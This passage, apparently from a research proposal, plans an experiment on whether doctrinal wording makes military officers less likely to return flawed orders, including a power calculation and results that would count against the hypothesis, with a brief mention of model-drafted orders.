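| Doctrinal, readers more lenient | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Doctrinal, readers less able to tell | 50% | 35% | 0.39 | 0.19 |

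Half of the flawed orders get through in both doctrinal outcomes. In one, readers become more lenient: they need more convincing before they return an order, but they can still tell good orders from bad about as well, with sensitivity slipping only from 1.37 to 1.28. In the other, their sensitivity falls sharply and their leniency hardly changes.

The remedy would differ in each case. A commander could make lenient readers stricter by requiring them to query any order that raises a doubt. Readers who cannot see the fault would instead need something that exposes it, such as a software check or a brief-back.

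Leniency is sometimes justified, because returning a sound order wastes time the battalion needs. Out of 100 flawed and 100 sound orders, the lenient readers in the table miss 20 more faults than readers of plain text but return 10 fewer sound orders. They do worse overall if a missed fault is more than half as harmful as a needless return, which it surely is when it could leave a company alone at a bridge.

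If only one order in ten is flawed, though, the lenient readers miss 20 more faults per 1,000 orders but avoid 90 needless returns. Their leniency does net harm only if a missed fault is more than 4.5 times as harmful as a needless return. A missed fault is still likely to be that harmful in an order for a dawn attack, but less likely to be in a routine training schedule.

### How many officers it would take

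To test whether doctrinal wording lowers the share of flawed orders that officers return from 70% to 50%, the researchers need about 93 officers in each group, with one judgment each. This gives them an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The calculation is

> n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.6 is the average of 70% and 50%, and the 0.4 is 1 minus 0.6.

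That makes 186 officers to compare the wordings of flawed orders. The researchers need another 186 to read sound orders, for a total of 372. If they only want the average effect of vocabulary, they can split each group equally between the two formats without adding anyone. To detect an equally large increase in the effect of vocabulary under five headings, compared with a memo, they would need roughly four times as many officers.

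The existing military studies are far smaller. The CADET experiment had nine judges, the War College had eight examiners, and even the 61 students in the staff college exercise would be too few for one group. The naval memo experiment recruited 262 officers, however, so recruiting 372 would be ambitious but possible. Cadets might be easier to recruit. Samotin (2026), of the US Military Academy, used a survey experiment to test whether militaries rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. But cadets have read far fewer orders than majors, and experience is one of the factors most likely to matter.

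Having each officer read several orders would reduce the number of officers needed. But a major who finds an impossible march in the first order will probably check the marches in all the others. The researchers could allow for this by analysing everyone's first order separately, but that analysis would need as many officers as a study in which each read only one order.

Even with 372 officers, some results would be uncertain. If the results exactly matched the lenient outcome in the table, the shift in leniency would be clear, at 0.48 with a margin of error of about 0.3. Sensitivity would fall by about 0.1, with a margin of about 0.6. The researchers could report that readers had become more lenient, but could not rule out that readers had also become noticeably worse at spotting faults. They would also have only about an even chance of detecting the fall from 20% to 10% in the share of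 sound orders returned. An 80% chance would require 199 officers in each group.

### Results that would count against the hypothesis

The hypothesis is that doctrinal wording leads officers to accept flawed orders that they would have returned if written in plain language. Equal return rates for the same faults would be the most direct evidence against it, provided the groups were large enough. If there were 93 officers in each group and both groups returned 70% of the flawed orders, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points either way, so a fall from 70% to 57% would still be possible. With 356 in each group, the margin would be about 7 points, and a fall of 10 points or more would be unlikely. The researchers should decide before they start how small an effect they are willing to ignore.

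The hypothesis would also fail if officers found more faults in the doctrinal version. This could well happen, since they are used to doctrinal terms and the standard format, and may find version F oddly wordy.

Officers might instead rate the doctrinal staff as more competent but return the same orders and find the same faults. The wording would then improve the staff's reputation without hiding faults in the order. Because each officer reads only one order, the experiment could not show whether that reputation makes readers less careful later.

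If the difference disappears once complaints about wording no longer count, officers disliked the plain text and were not misled by the doctrinal text. If it appears only between the memo and the five-paragraph order, the format is responsible, and changing the vocabulary would not help. If it appears among cadets but not among majors, the problem is mainly one for schools and junior staffs.

A result in favour of the hypothesis would also need careful interpretation. Half the doctrinal orders in the experiment are flawed by design, and officers might accept more of them out of a habit that was reasonable when trained staffs wrote every order. The later run, in which half the readers learn that a model drafted the order, would test whether officers drop the habit when it no longer applies. But a quiet classroom would not reproduce the conditions at Harlow. An officer who catches the problem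 with the march in version B at a desk, knowing that researchers will check the answer, might still miss it at midnight with four hours to write an order.
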